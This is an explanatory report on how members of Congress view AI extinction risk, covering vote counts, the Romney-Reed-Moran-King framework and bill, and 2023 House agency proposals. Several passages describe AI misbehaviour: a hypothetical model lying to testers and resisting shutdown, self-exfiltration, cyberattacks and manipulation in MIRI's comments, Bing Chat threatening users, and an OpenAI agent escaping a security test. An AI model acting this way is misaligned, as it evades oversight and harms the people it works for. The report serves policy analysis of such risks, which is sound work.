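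The midterms explain less about the senators' responses. Kelly, Gallego, Cruz and Murphy were not up for election in 2026, although Rozen points out that Kelly and Murphy were possible presidential candidates for 2028. An electoral motive also doesn't make a member insincere, because a politician can be frightened and know that voters are too. The responses are good evidence that by September 2026 members of both parties could treat extinction warnings as a respectable subject. What members did after the posts stopped circulating is better evidence of whether they believed the warnings.

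Most of the members who took a further step in September had been working on AI before Coxon resigned. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Sanders arranged a closed briefing for colleagues with Geoffrey Hinton and others, and on September 23 he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (PBS News, 2026). None of the likely newcomers in the House signed the Trahan and Beyer letter, but this is only weak evidence against them, because the organizers presented the signers as the House's leaders on AI and may not have asked anyone else. Morelle had promised action in the next Congress, so his promise can't be tested before January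 2027.

Cruz kept negotiating, and the bill grew more ambitious. By September 14 the senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A senator might support such a bill out of fear of AI, or mainly to override the state laws.

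Two weeks later the talks had stopped. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session and added, "I'm frustrated by that." By October 1 a Republican objection had also blocked an AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

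## Counting the members who have warned

Three days after Jacob Coxon's post, Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reported that dozens of lawmakers in both parties were promoting new proposals to regulate AI. "Dozens" is a reporter's estimate, and a member can want to regulate AI without fearing extinction. At least two people have tried to count the worried members more systematically. One got about 20 in January 2026 and the other got 162 that November, and much of the difference comes from their counting different things.

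### The January 2026 study

Zephaniah Roe published *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) on January 16 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Roe spent a few hundred dollars on having AI models research every sitting member of Congress:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model with access to web search, looked for each member's public statements on AI and compiled quotations and notes.
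2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored each member on three scales: how seriously the member takes AGI, how concerned he or she is about existential risk, and how much he or she focuses on competition with China.
3. Roe plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress, to see whether the parties differed.

On the second scale, Roe tried to exclude fear of China by telling GPT-4o to give the highest scores to politicians who think AI is a risk to humanity and "not just the US".

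Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and Roe left them off the plots. Roe judged that roughly 20 of the others take AGI seriously and saw no partisan split among them. On existential risk, most of the highest scorers were Democrats, though Roe thought the plot looked "mostly like noise". Members of both parties tended to have China in mind when they talked about AI, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to focus only on China.

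Roe also thought that moderates might worry less about extinction than members at either end of the political spectrum, because the dots on the plot seemed to form a U. A reader suggested that the U could be an illusion caused by the small number of moderates. Few members worry about extinction, so the bottom of the plot is crowded and the gap in the middle is hard to see there. The gap stands out near the top, where there are few dots. Roe found this explanation reasonable and still suspected that the U was real, but admitted there was no strong evidence for it.

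Roe also concluded that "those who know the technology fear it", because three of the members most concerned about AI safety, Bill Foster, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, have some technical background. Three people are too few to show this, and Beyer's interest in AI policy may have come before his technical studies.

### How the scores can mislead

GPT-4o's score for a member is an average. A language model assigns a probability to each number it might write next, and Roe averaged those numbers, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking only the one the model picked. For example, if GPT-4o gave a 50% chance to 90 and a 50% chance to 30, the member would score 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60. This uses more of the information in the model's output than a single pick would, but a 60 can mean either that the member is moderately worried or that GPT-4o's probabilities were split between very worried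 and hardly worried. Roe called the scores noisy but said they contained "much more signal than noise".

A bigger problem is that a member who has said nothing in public may still be worried. At the House China committee's hearing in June 2025, Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. If he was right, some of them were frightened without saying so. Johnson is not on Roe's list either. The count could also err in the opposite direction, because a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, as a reader who works in policy warned Roe.

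A single vivid quotation can also distort a member's score. Roe cites Lieu's remark that AI could "destroy the world, literally", but in Lieu's 2023 speeches "destroy the world" was only the name of a category. In 2024 Lieu was not convinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced AI. "Okay, maybe we should be scared" of frontier models, he said in POLITICO's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, but he would need to know what harm Congress was trying to stop before legislating. Lieu's score could be quite different depending on which of these remarks Claude found.

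Models can easily misread relayed warnings, especially if someone has already trimmed them. At the June 2025 hearing, Jill Tokuda told a witness that his "testimony makes clear" that artificial superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats we face. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes her without the reference to his testimony, so the idea seems to be entirely hers. Her full sentence still narrowly counts as a first-person warning, because people don't usually say that testimony "makes clear" something they doubt. Other quotations on the page begin with "Some experts warn" or "Industry leaders have publicly acknowledged", and a model that looked only for frightening words could also count those as first-person warnings.

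### A recount of Roe's list

Roe's list of "roughly 20" has 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders. Roe quotes all of them except Representative Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, whom Roe included because he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book. The table sorts the members only by the main quotation Roe prints for each.

| What the quotation is about | Members | Number |
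|---|---|---|
| First-person warning of extinction or loss of control | Bernie Sanders, Brad Sherman, Don Beyer, Debbie Wasserman Schultz | 4 |
| AI that deceives people | Bill Foster | 1 |
| A question about loss of control | Jill Tokuda | 1 |
| Making AI safe, with no danger named | Raja Krishnamoorthi, Nathaniel Moran | 2 |
| Misuse | Mike Rounds | 1 |
| Winning a race or a "war" for AI | Pete Ricketts, Bruce Westerman, and Representatives Rick Crawford (Republican, Arkansas), Brett Guthrie (Republican, Kentucky) and Nancy Mace (Republican, South Carolina) | 5 |
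| Harm to democracy or national values | Chris Murphy, Josh Hawley | 2 |
| No particular danger | Richard Blumenthal, Ted Lieu, Senator Elissa Slotkin (Democrat, Michigan) and Representative Eric Burlison (Republican, Missouri) | 4 |
| No quotation | Dan Crenshaw | 1 |

Some of these are close calls. Wasserman Schultz's warning barely counts as first-person. Foster would be a fifth if deception counted as loss of control rather than as a route to it. Westerman mostly expresses regret in his quotation, and only his mention of a race comes close to stating a concern.

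China comes up less in the quotations than in Roe's descriptions of the members. Roe describes six members as concerned only or mostly about losing an AI race to China, but only Crawford's and Mace's quotations name the country. Slotkin and Burlison are among the six, but their quotations mention neither China nor a race. In hers, Slotkin compares AI to nuclear weapons and asks who should use them and under what rules. Roe's descriptions may still be right, since they draw on Claude's longer notes, which Roe also published.

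The total depends heavily on the rule for counting:

| Rule | Members out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Takes AGI seriously, in Roe's judgment | 21 |
| Roe calls the member "safety-pilled", even with a qualifier such as "somewhat" or "maybe" | 14 |
| Gave a first-person warning of extinction or loss of control at any time before the study | At least 8 |
| Gives such a warning in the quotation that Roe prints | 4 |
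| Warns of extinction in that quotation | 3 |

Counting earlier statements doubles the total from four to eight. The list quotes Blumenthal only as saying that the future is "here and now", but in July 2023 he warned of AI that resists being turned off. Lieu had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Krishnamoorthi had warned about AGI at the China committee's hearing, and Tokuda had endorsed the witness's warning there. Using one quotation per member can therefore understate their concern as well as exaggerate it.

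Of the four members quoted giving a warning in the first person, three are Democrats and the fourth, Sanders, caucuses with them. All five quotations about a race come from Republicans. The parties therefore differ more than Roe's list, with ten names from each, first suggests, but this comparison rests on nine quotations.

### Counts of attention and attitudes

Older counts measured how often Congress discussed AI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used Bloomberg Government figures for 2001 to 2020. In the Congress that sat from January 2019 to January 2021, 173 pieces of legislation concerned or mentioned AI, as did 243 reports by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members. Committees commissioned another 70 reports on AI. The combined total was more than three times that of the previous Congress. These counts don't separate warnings from praise. They could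 also miss some early warnings, because the search used terms such as "artificial intelligence" and Sherman preferred the phrase "engineered intelligence".

In June 2026 the journalist Anusha Mathur published a database of members' attitudes to AI, described in NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. She found enough statements and bills to classify 256 members as critical, positive or mixed. (Her party totals of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255.) Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats generally critical, while less than 15% of each party held the opposite view.

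This is consistent with Roe's finding that taking AGI seriously is not partisan, because Mathur asked a different question. A member can criticize AI over privacy or electricity bills without ever thinking about extinction, and a member who expects AGI soon can welcome it.

Mathur also emailed every member to ask whether the label was right, which Roe did not do. Staff for a number of Democrats objected to "critical", and she moved about a dozen of them, roughly 9% of the Democrats in her database, to "mixed". One was Dave Min, whom she had labeled critical because of his remark about a revolution at the April 2026 roundtable. His office replied with a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". The objections show how much a label can depend on one remark, but they don't prove that the first labels were wrong. An office has political reasons to soften a member's position, and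 Mathur noticed that some Democrats were uncomfortable being seen as fully anti-AI.

Surveys of congressional staff can cover members who have said nothing in public, but the published results are about legislation. In Punchbowl News' *Canvass AI*, most of the Capitol Hill staff surveyed said their member thought it important to prioritize legislation on the risks of AI, but "risks" could mean anything from deepfakes to extinction. Only 13% expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year. The survey is probably from early 2024 or shortly before, since it also asked about reauthorizing the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress did in May 2024. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) found that 57% of aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules, but this question was about who should regulate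 AI, not how dangerous it is.

Academics have surveyed other officials directly. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states. If enough members of Congress answered a confidential survey, it would be much better evidence of their private beliefs than any search of their statements.

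Other sources are sometimes cited as if they were counts. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) concludes that "many" American policymakers and experts recognize extreme risks from both misuse and loss of control, and supports this with selected quotations but no total. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reports more than 100 briefings for members and their staff. That figure measures the group's lobbying, and attending a briefing doesn't show that a member agrees with it.

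### What changed by November 2026

Roe's and Mathur's counts predate the news of the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation, so they are now mainly useful as a baseline. Mark Kelly, Anna Paulina Luna, Ruben Gallego, Johnny Olszewski, Joe Morelle and Greg Landsman called for action in September, and none of them is on Roe's list. Landsman, at least, had spoken about AI policy before, telling NOTUS in June that people needed protection from concentrated wealth, the cost of data centers and chatbots that say dangerous things to children.

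These six would count as members who want Congress to act, but not as members who have personally warned of extinction or loss of control, because reporters quoted none of them naming either danger. If only personal warnings count, the July breach may have mattered more than Coxon's post, since Lieu and Josh Gottheimer cited the breach in their August warnings and Hawley's September letter was about it.

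The largest count came later, on November 19, when *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) reported that 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress had made statements "taking catastrophic risk seriously", which earned them an A or a B on Amram's scale. Claude graded everyone first. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade and changed a few, but checked the House less thoroughly, so the Senate figure is more reliable. Amram also mentions a similar tracker, DConAI, which covers more topics and shows how support changes over time but has probably had less human review.

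The 162 members are about eight times as many as Roe found ten months earlier, but concern may not have grown that much. Amram's category is broader, because "catastrophic" can include misuse and a B is enough to qualify. Amram also collected posts from X, where members can react to the news within minutes.

Even an A from Amram does not always mean that a member has warned of extinction. Amram gives a "strong" A to Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, and quotes him saying that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today". He was speaking for himself, but in that sentence he did not say what the risks were or how bad they could get. Amram gives Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic leader, a B.

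The two counts also cover different people. Roe studied the members sitting in January 2026, while Amram counted those who will serve in the Congress that convenes on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). Some of the increase may therefore have come from voters replacing members rather than from members changing their minds.

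## The Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed (a Rhode Island Democrat), Jerry Moran and Angus King (a Maine independent who caucuses with the Democrats) set out a plan in writing, and eight months later they turned it into a bill. The plan shows what they would do about the dangers they named, which a count of warnings can't. It is good evidence of which dangers the four together thought deserved a law but, like any joint text, weaker evidence of what each of them feared.

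### The letter of April 16, 2024

The senators sent their plan with a letter dated April 16, 2024 to Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich (a New Mexico Democrat) and Todd Young (an Indiana Republican), who led the Senate's working group on AI. They acknowledged the group's concerns about disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, and asked it to also guard against four "extreme risks": the development of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons.

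Most of their evidence came from national security officials and weapons researchers. At Maggie Hassan's September 2023 hearing, a witness testified that the government might lack the authority to deal with such risks. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory told another committee that a small group working in secret could use AI to develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. FBI Director Christopher Wray expected AI to soon make hackers more capable.

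The evidence is weakest on how much AI adds to what a determined person can already do. One researcher got a chatbot to explain how to build a dirty bomb, but noted that his first results were "broadly available online". The senators conceded that a dedicated person could find much of the biological information online too. They argued that the danger grows when one tool gathers it all and explains it to people with no training. That is plausible, but none of the findings they quoted measures how much further a novice gets with AI than with a search engine.

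The letter does not warn of loss of control, although the senators had come across the subject. When discussing biological weapons, they cited a statement to a Senate forum titled "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The omission is somewhat significant because the senators chose the letter's scope. Their other work may explain that choice. King, for example, co-chaired a commission on cyber defense and led the subcommittee responsible for nuclear forces, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024).

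Romney used broader language outside the letter. In the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, he said AI brought enormous risks to national security "and our humanity at large". His next sentence was about foreign adversaries and "bad actors" misusing AI, so the remark, like his comment to Roll Call about "existential" consequences, is best read as a fear of what people might do with it.

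### One model's path through the framework

The framework applied only to models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the 10²⁶ figure from President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In April 2024 they described such models as "still yet to be developed".

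Suppose a company wants to build Heron, an imaginary general-purpose model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Heron would go through five stages:

1. Computing power. The company rents a data center. The owner checks who the customer is, taking particular care with foreign customers, and reports the large rental to a federal overseer.
2. Notice. The company tells the overseer about Heron before training begins.
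3. Training. If the data center averages 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, training takes about 87 days. The company builds in safeguards against the four dangers and follows cybersecurity standards, so that nobody leaks or steals the model. The overseer could require reports on both.
4. Evaluation. Before release, Heron undergoes an evaluation of whether its safeguards are good enough.
5. License. The evaluation finds that Heron gives a little too much help with nerve agents, so the overseer licenses it for vetted customers only. If the risk had been low, the company could have got a license to release Heron as open source, for anyone to download.

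Suppose that during testing Heron also lies to its testers and tries to stop them from switching it off. The overseer could not refuse a license for that reason, because the evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against the four dangers. It is less clear whether the overseer could refuse one if Heron breaks into an outside computer and copies itself there. A strict overseer might treat its hacking skills as a cyber risk, but would still be assessing whether Heron could help someone build a cyber weapon, not whether it obeys its developers.

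The senators left one way for the framework to cover loss of control later. The overseer would have to study new risks and report on them to Congress, which could then change the law.

They also left open who the overseer would be, and offered four options:

- A new body drawn from several agencies, modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks.
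- The Department of Commerce, which already sets technical standards and controls exports.
- The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with nuclear secrets.
- A new agency, on the grounds that the risks do not fit neatly into any existing agency's work.

Whichever they chose, the senators wanted it to employ both weapons specialists and AI scientists.

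### The request to add loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, sent comments on May 17, 2024, the deadline. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" and asked the senators to add the danger they had left out.

MIRI argued that a model can do great harm even when its user is well-meaning and well-informed. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, which Microsoft had neither intended nor expected. The harm was minor, but MIRI thought that being unable to predict a model's behavior would matter much more once models could act on their own. Its examples were a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies itself out of its developer's computers, or manipulates the people in charge of it.

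Since this danger comes from the model itself, it can arise before anyone outside the company has used the model. MIRI therefore wanted tests from the training stage onward, and security standards designed to prevent the model from escaping as well as from being stolen. A license required at release would do nothing about a model that had already escaped. Two years later, OpenAI's agent escaped from a security test, which is the kind of accident these additions were meant to address.

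MIRI pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily committed to monitoring their models for such behavior. The framework would have required less of the two companies on this danger than they had promised.

The best defense of the senators' narrower test is that misuse is easier to test for than loss of control. To test for misuse, experts can list the most dangerous things a person might ask for and see whether the model helps. To test for loss of control, they need to know everything the model can do, and MIRI admitted that this would probably take significant new research. An agency can't fairly deny a license based on a test that nobody knows how to run. But MIRI also wrote that tests for misuse have a milder form of the same problem, and the senators were willing to make licenses depend on those tests.

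### IBM's case against licensing

IBM opposed any licensing. Chris Padilla, its vice president for government affairs, told reporters in 2024 that the government should instead make developers and users of AI legally liable for the harm they cause, according to Roll Call. He also argued for open-source AI, saying that thousands of outside developers who can examine a model may find its dangers better than a single company checking its own product. IBM compared open-source AI to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs on its mainframes.

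Liability is a reasonable answer to harms that a company can pay for, but a poor one to the four dangers in the framework. No company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and the threat of a lawsuit deters a developer only if it expects to survive the disaster and lose in court. The comparison to Linux is also weak, because people who use Linux want its flaws fixed, whereas a terrorist who had downloaded a dangerous model would be happy to keep the flawed version. Open release is also a problem because, as MIRI notes in its comments, anyone with a copy of a model can quickly and cheaply undo its safety training with a little more training.

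IBM's position also suited its business, since a federal licensing system could have restricted the open models it was promoting to compete with OpenAI and Microsoft. The objection could still be valid, because licensing tends to favor companies that can afford the paperwork, and the senators themselves wrote that new requirements must not "bar new entrants". Their main protection for small developers was the 10²⁶ threshold, because few companies could pay for that much computing.

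### The December 2024 bill

On December 19, 2024, two weeks before Romney left Congress, the senators introduced a bill based on the framework. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists Romney as sponsor and Reed, Jerry Moran, King and Hassan as cosponsors. The framework's title referred to mitigating extreme risks, but the bill's title was probably meant to appeal to the Republicans who had just won the White House and both chambers, since Romney said he hoped the bill would be a starting point for "Congress and the incoming administration".

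The bill would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, with a $50 million budget. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would have led the office and worked with eight other agencies and offices, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency. This plan in effect combined the senators' first two options for an overseer.

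| | April framework | December bill |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations, and general-purpose or built for sensitive fields | The same, if people in the United States can use them |
| Computing power | Sellers and renters report large transactions | Sellers vet foreign customers; owners of the largest data centers report their locations |
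| Before training | Developer notifies the overseer | No notice required |
| Before release | Evaluation and a license, in tiers | Developer runs a test and sends in the results |
| If the overseer does nothing | Developer can't release the model | Developer can release the model |
| Penalties | None specified | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |

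The bill's biggest change was dropping the license. Heron's developer would need permission to release it under the framework, but under the bill the developer would run its own tests on Heron and notify the office, which could spend up to 90 days reviewing the results and then prohibit the release. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* described this as a "take-home test" with "a presumption of approval". The bill also dropped the tiers, so the office could ban Heron or allow its release, but could not approve it for vetted customers only.

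MIRI had warned against letting AI companies evaluate their own systems. That warning applies better to the bill than to the framework, though not perfectly, because the office would write the test and judge the results by a standard rubric, and it could demand more material.

It is less clear whether the developer would have to wait for the review to finish. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window. But the text reproduced in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) explicitly bans only the release of a model that the office has already prohibited. The bill left timelines to later regulations, so a company might have been able to release a model before the review finished.

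The bill improved on the letter by adding an important comparison that the senators' evidence in April had lacked. The office would have had to establish a "baseline risk", meaning how well a person could create each kind of threat without a frontier model, and the test would have measured how much Heron added to that.

On loss of control, however, the bill was more restrictive than the framework. The under secretary "may not require" developers to use the test for any risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber ones. The same limit applied to the safety practices the office could demand during training. The framework had left out loss of control, and the senators, who had MIRI's comments by then, turned that omission into a prohibition. They may have wanted to assure companies that the office's powers would not keep growing, so the limit doesn't prove that they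 dismissed the danger. The office would still have had to study new risks, but its first report was not due until three years after the bill became law.

Romney's public statement narrowed too. In December he reused his April sentence about AI's enormous risks to national security but left out "and our humanity at large".

Some of the bill's supporters described it more dramatically than its sponsors did. MacKenzie wrote in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a press release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the bill would guard against both "misuse and misalignment". "Existential" is defensible if it refers to an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone, but "misalignment" is not, because a model that pursues the wrong goals could pass the bill's test as long as it didn't help with weapons. Anyone who relied on the press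 release would wrongly conclude that five senators had sponsored a bill on loss of control.

### What happened to the bill

Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) records two actions on the bill, its introduction and its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, both on December 19, 2024. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, the same day Romney left the Senate. There was no time for even a hearing, so introducing the bill that late was a way of leaving a text for others to pick up.

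Reed, Jerry Moran, King and Hassan all stayed in the Senate, but there is no sign that they or anyone else reintroduced the bill. This suggests that Romney had led the effort, though the four may also have judged that a bill giving regulators new powers had little chance under President Trump.

Parts of the framework reappeared in other lawmakers' proposals. A House draft from June 2026 would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The center is the Commerce Department's former AI Safety Institute, which would have given the new office technical advice under Romney's bill. The draft that Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026 also included the power to block a model's release.

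### The trouble with 10²⁶ operations

Any revival of the bill would need a different threshold. The advantage of counting operations is that a developer can estimate the number before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The disadvantage is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. MIRI warned the senators about this in 2024, estimating that the computing needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in April 2024 would take, t months later,

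10²⁶ × 2^(−t/8) operations.

By December 2026, 32 months had passed, and the figure would have halved four times, to about 6 × 10²⁴. A company could build a model equal to Heron with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, and skip every stage of the framework.

The senators had expected to revise the threshold. But the bill only required the commerce secretary to recommend changes to Congress every two years, and in that time the computing needed would fall to an eighth. Congress would then presumably have had to pass another law. MIRI had wanted the regulator to have the power to change the threshold.

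Anthropic confirmed the problem in December 2026, when its chief science officer published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). The operation counts include the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The senators meant to cover the most advanced models in the world, but their bill would have exempted most of the models that one of the leading companies released that year.

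In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, the threshold would still have covered Mythos, the model whose hacking skills worried House members in April 2026. But it would have covered Mythos because of the model's size, and a later, more efficient model with the same skills could fall below the threshold.

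Lowering the threshold could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised this objection in November 2026 to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times higher. By MIRI's rate, however, even 10²⁵ was by then slightly too high to cover everything the senators' threshold would have covered in 2024.

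The senators wanted the threshold to cover models that could help a novice build a weapon while burdening only the richest developers, but it can no longer do both. As models with that ability become cheaper to build, the threshold has to fall to keep covering them, and it will reach ever smaller companies. Keeping it high enough to spare those companies will leave dangerous models uncovered.

Kaplan considers computing power a poor guide to what a model can do. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators instead assess a finished model's abilities, how much AI is helping to develop its successors, and whether the model can escape monitoring. Romney's bill would have barred the office from requiring a test of whether a model can escape monitoring, unless the office could classify such an escape as a cyber risk.

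## House proposals in 2023 for a federal AI agency and a national commission

In a January 2023 article in the New York Times, Ted Lieu argued that the country needed a federal agency for AI and that Congress should set up a commission to design it. The article did not mention extinction or loss of control. In 2024, Mitt Romney and his colleagues instead identified the dangers they wanted to regulate but left open who should regulate them.

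### Lieu's case for an agency

Lieu based his argument for an agency on his experience with one bill. He and his staff spent more than two years working with privacy and technology experts on legislation about police use of facial recognition. He introduced it in 2022 and expected to need more time to gather the votes. Because facial recognition is only one application of AI, he concluded that it would be "virtually impossible" for Congress to pass a law for each application. He argued that an agency could move faster than Congress, hire experts, and reverse mistaken decisions.

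His model for the agency was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He wrote that Congress created an agency to regulate drugs even though the way a drug's molecules affect millions of different people is complicated and not well understood. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that AI is too mysterious to regulate, but it is less helpful as a design for an agency. The FDA approves a drug for a stated purpose, and a trial can measure how well it works and what harm it does. The same chatbot can help with homework, contracts or hacking, and in 2023 no test covered everything it might do.

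Lieu wrote that a smart toaster may not need regulation but a self-driving car that can go over 100 miles an hour does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already regulates cars, so the car example supports hiring AI experts there at least as well as it supports a new agency.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was already drafting guidelines on managing the risks of AI, but companies were free to ignore them. In August 2023, Don Beyer told the Washington Examiner that NIST was the best existing body for the job but could not penalize anyone, so he favored a separate agency (*Leading House Democrat advocates new agency to regulate AI*, 2023). He called the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had recently made to the White House "the first step towards self-regulation, which I don't trust".

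Lieu did not write a bill to create the agency, because he thought that going from almost no regulation to a whole agency "would not pass Congress". He wanted a nonpartisan commission to work out how to structure the agency, which types of AI it should regulate and what standards it should apply. According to TIME, he also thought Congress had to understand AI before regulating it. A commission's report could inform members, but those who dislike regulation could still vote no.

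### The one agency bill in the House

No House bill of 2023 appears to have proposed an AI agency outright. In *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*, Lenhart (2023) surveyed bills introduced up to October 24, 2023, and listed only one House bill under new agencies, the reintroduced Online Privacy Act. Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University, left out some subjects, such as financial services, and warned that she had probably missed some proposals.

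Representatives Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, both California Democrats, introduced the Online Privacy Act in April 2023 and were its only sponsors, according to LegiScan's *Online Privacy Act of 2023* (2023). The bill would have created an independent Digital Privacy Agency, led by a director whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm for a six-year term. The agency could have written and enforced binding rules. It would also have taken over the Federal Trade Commission's powers to write privacy rules and its employees who worked mainly on privacy.

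Such an agency would have mattered to AI companies because they train models on personal data. But its powers would have covered only what companies do with that data, so a model that escaped from its developer would have fallen under the agency's authority only if personal data was involved.

Senators made bolder proposals. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill for a commission that would license the dominant online platforms. In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent body to license advanced models such as GPT-4. Their framework was the closest proposal in Congress to the agency Lieu had in mind, but it was not yet a bill.

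### The National AI Commission Act

Lieu introduced the *National AI Commission Act* on June 20, 2023, with Eshoo and Representative Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. The bill would have set up a 20-member commission in the legislative branch. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and the Senate would each have appointed three members. The president would have appointed the other eight, but would have had to choose four of them from lists drawn up by the opposing party's leaders in the two chambers. Under President Joe Biden, each party would therefore have supplied 10 commissioners.

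Every commissioner needed a background in at least one of four fields:

- computer science or the technical side of AI
- civil society, including civil liberties, ethics and the creative community
- industry and workforce
- government, including national security

No field could account for a majority of the commission's members, but the bill set no minimum for any field. A commission of ten executives and ten former officials, with no computer scientists, would have qualified. Lieu surely didn't intend that, since he wanted a commission to bring in expertise.

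The commission was to review how federal agencies oversaw AI and whether they had the capacity to do so, and to recommend any new "governmental structures". It also had to develop a binding approach that sorted uses of AI by whether they posed "unacceptable risks, high or limited risks, and minimal risks". The European Union was negotiating a law with the same levels at the time. In January Lieu had called an agency necessary, but under the bill the commission only had to consider the "feasibility" of a structure to oversee powerful general-purpose systems, and could have decided against an agency.

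The table shows the bill's deadlines and the latest date for each step if the bill had become law on the day Lieu introduced it.

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of all members | 45 days after enactment | August 4, 2023 |
| First meeting | 60 days after enactment | August 19, 2023 |
| Interim report, with proposals for any urgent action | 6 months after the appointment of all members | February 4, 2024 |
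| Final report, with a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework" | 6 months after the interim report | August 4, 2024 |
| Follow-up report | 1 year after the final report | August 4, 2025 |
| Commission closes | 30 days after the follow-up report | September 3, 2025 |

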